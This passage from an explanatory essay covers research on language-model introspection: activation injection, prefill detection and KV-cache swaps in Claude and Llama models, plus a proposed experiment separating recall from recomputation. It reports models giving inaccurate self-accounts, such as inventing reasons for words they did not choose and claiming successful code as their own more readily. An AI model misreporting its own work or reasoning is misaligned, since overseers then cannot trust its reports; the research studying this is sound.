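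These scores don't show that the models remembered writing anything. Rewording inserted reasoning in another model's style made Anthropic's models much more likely to detect it. In one set of transcripts, hidden formatting tags had revealed which turns were inserted, and detection rates changed substantially once the researchers removed the tags. Some models were also more likely to claim programming work as their own if it had succeeded. Opus 4.6 denied writing nearly all the programming transcripts it saw, including most of its own successful ones. An outsider who knew the model's style could use the same cues, so recognizing text this way fails Lindsey's internality criterion. An experiment on remembered intentions has to keep the visible text the same and change only what happened inside the network.

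### The disowned word

Lindsey did this with the "bread" conversation described at the start, always filling in the unrelated word as the model's answer. When the user then asks whether the model meant to say the word, Claude models usually answer that they did not.

Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the visible text unchanged, but injected a vector for "bread" into the model's activations while it processed the sentence, before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 now often claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and explained why the word had come to mind. The explanation had to be made up, because Lindsey had supplied both the word and the vector. People in the choice-blindness experiments did much the same when they defended a photograph they hadn't chosen.

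The comparison covered 50 pairs of a sentence and an inserted word, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each reply disowned the word. Several controls narrow down the explanation:

- Injecting a different, randomly chosen concept tested whether any disturbance would have done. The concept had to match the inserted word to have the full effect.
- Injecting the matching concept *after* the inserted word, while the model processed the user's question, did not make it more willing to claim the word. So having "bread" active when the question arrives isn't enough.
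- Asking the model to copy out the original sentence tested whether the injection had simply overwritten what it had read.

The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the network. Injecting two-thirds of the way through, where Opus 4.1 was best at reporting injected thoughts, had no effect on whether the model disowned the word. Lindsey takes this as a sign that the two abilities rely on different mechanisms. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect of the models in the study.

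In this experiment, the researcher changed an earlier state of the model in a specific way, which caused the model to claim falsely that it had meant "bread". This error is informative because a model that judged the word only by how well it fitted the visible conversation would have denied meaning it every time.

Lindsey suggests the network compares the word with what it had been about to say. At the position just before "bread", it had already computed which words were likely to come next, and this prediction is the nearest thing it has to an intention to say a particular word. The last layer's output never enters the cache, but the keys and values of earlier layers do, and those layers may already contain something close to the final prediction. Some attention heads could then check whether the word that appeared matches the one the network had prepared.

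### A topic before the first word

Researchers can look for the stored intention directly in an open model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) mainly studies Llama-3.1-70B. It pairs vague prompts with specific ones in eight areas. For food, the vague prompt was "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the specific one was a request to describe haggis.

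Asvin G. and Lindsey first ran each vague prompt 50 times with random sampling. In all eight areas, the version trained as an assistant chose the same topic far more consistently than the base version. They conclude that the assistant version commits to a topic before its first word. The consistency alone doesn't establish this, because a model that always says "pizza" may have a strong tendency to say it when it reaches that word, without having settled on it beforehand, like the Hangman host that kept revealing "planet".

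A second test gives better evidence. The researchers started the model's answer with "Haggis is", after either the request to describe haggis or the vague request to think of a food, and measured how uncertain the model was about each following word. In every area, the assistant version was more uncertain after the vague prompt, as it would be if the inserted opening conflicted with a topic it had prepared. The base version showed the opposite pattern, although it should have shown the same one if the cause were simply that vague prompts allow more ways to continue.

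Next, the researchers told the model there was a 50% chance that someone else had written the beginning of its answer. The model had to answer the question, analyse its answer for signs of an insertion, and end with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". The researchers used the five areas in which the model reliably noticed short insertions: food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology. When an answer to the vague prompt began with an inserted "Haggis is", the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99, depending on the area.

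The researchers then replaced the cached keys and values at the user's words with those computed from the specific prompt, which had the same number of tokens. They left the answer's entries unchanged. The model now classified the inserted words as its own, with the probability of a "prefilled" verdict falling below 0.01 in four of the five areas and to 0.16 for chemical elements.

The swap also worked in reverse. The model answered the vague prompt with nothing inserted and correctly judged that the answer was its own. When the researchers replaced the entries for the user's words with those from the haggis prompt, it wrongly concluded that someone had started its answer for it. They could produce this error in all eight areas, though the required timing of the swap varied.

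The model's stated reasons don't reflect any of this. In one published example, about a colour, the model judged its answer to be prefilled because the first sentence seemed "a bit more poetic" than its usual tone. The cache swap reverses the verdict without changing the answer's tone.

### Recall or recomputation

A model could judge an inserted word by consulting a stored trace of what it had been about to say, or by going back to the question and working out what it would say now. Lindsey raises both possibilities and notes intermediate cases, because the model can draw on anything from the raw words to a nearly finished prediction.

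In ordinary use, recall and recomputation give the same answer, because the network can compute the same things again from the same text. A person can't always do this, because their mood or train of thought may have changed since they spoke. Someone who only watches a model's behaviour therefore can't tell which method it used. To find out, an experimenter has to put something into the cache that the text would not have produced.

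Lindsey's injection altered the entries for the sentence itself. The result rules out recomputation from the words alone, since the words were the same in every condition, but the model could still have recomputed its answer from the altered entries. If it later recomputed what the sentence would bring to mind, it would use those entries, and "bread" would come out as a natural answer. It would then accept the word without consulting any record of an earlier intention. The failure of the later injection doesn't exclude this, because that injection left the sentence's entries unchanged and so would not have affected the recomputation.

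The timing of the cache swap rules out another kind of recall, in which Llama registered surprise when "Haggis is" appeared, stored it with the answer and used it later. The swap reversed the verdict even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model began its analysis. By then any surprise was already in the answer's cache entries, which they hadn't changed. They also split the effect of the swap into a part along their directions for surprise and uncertainty and a remainder. The first part alone left the verdict unchanged, while the remainder reproduced the whole effect. The model therefore seems to compare the prompt and answer when it has to give its verdict.

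Asvin G. and Lindsey describe what the model uses at that point as its stored intent. Their evidence is weakest here, because the replacement entries come from a prompt that names the topic. After the swap, the cache represents a request to describe haggis instead of a request to think of a food, and an answer that begins "Haggis is" fits the new request. A model without any stored intention could reach the right verdict by comparing the question with the answer. The reverse swap has the same problem, since an answer about pizza is a strange response to a question about haggis, whoever wrote it.

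A quick check would be to make the swap and ask the model to repeat the user's question. If it replies that the user asked about haggis, the swap has changed the question. A prompt that leads to haggis without naming it, such as a request for Scotland's national dish, would help only a little, because it is still a different question with haggis as the natural answer.

### Separating the two

A better experiment would compare runs in which the user made the same request but the model made different choices. The researcher asks the model to consider two foods in its private reasoning, choose one there, and then write only "I have one in mind." Because sampling is random, the model will choose haggis in some runs and pizza in others. The researcher keeps pairs of runs in which the private reasoning mentions both foods and is equally long, so that the runs differ mainly in which food the model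 chose.

From then on, the researcher blocks the model's attention to the private reasoning. The question and the sentence "I have one in mind" remain and are identical in both runs. But the network computed its entries for that sentence while it could still attend to the reasoning, so those entries may contain information about the choice. The researcher then inserts "Haggis" as the model's next word and asks whether the model meant to say it.

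| Source of the cached entries for "I have one in mind" | Verdict on "Haggis" if the model recalls its choice | Verdict if it recomputes from the visible text |
|---|---|---|
| The run in which it chose haggis | Meant it | The same in all three cases |
| The run in which it chose pizza | Didn't mean it | The same in all three cases |
| Rebuilt from the visible text | No choice to recall | The same in all three cases |

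If the model relies on a trace of its earlier choice, swapping these entries between the two runs should reverse the verdicts. The swap can't change the question, because both sets of entries belong to the same sentence in the same visible conversation. The model could still be working out afresh what it would say, with the trace influencing the result. But its verdict would then depend on something that only the earlier choice had left behind, so there is little reason not to call this recall.

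The test needs a control, because identical verdicts in every condition could mean that the choice never reached the stored entries. In separate copies of each run, the researcher should insert nothing and let the model name its food, with the private reasoning still blocked. If the model usually names the food it chose in that run, the stored entries contain a trace of the choice that the model can use. If it still judges the inserted "Haggis" the same way whichever food it chose, it doesn't use that trace when asked what it meant to say.
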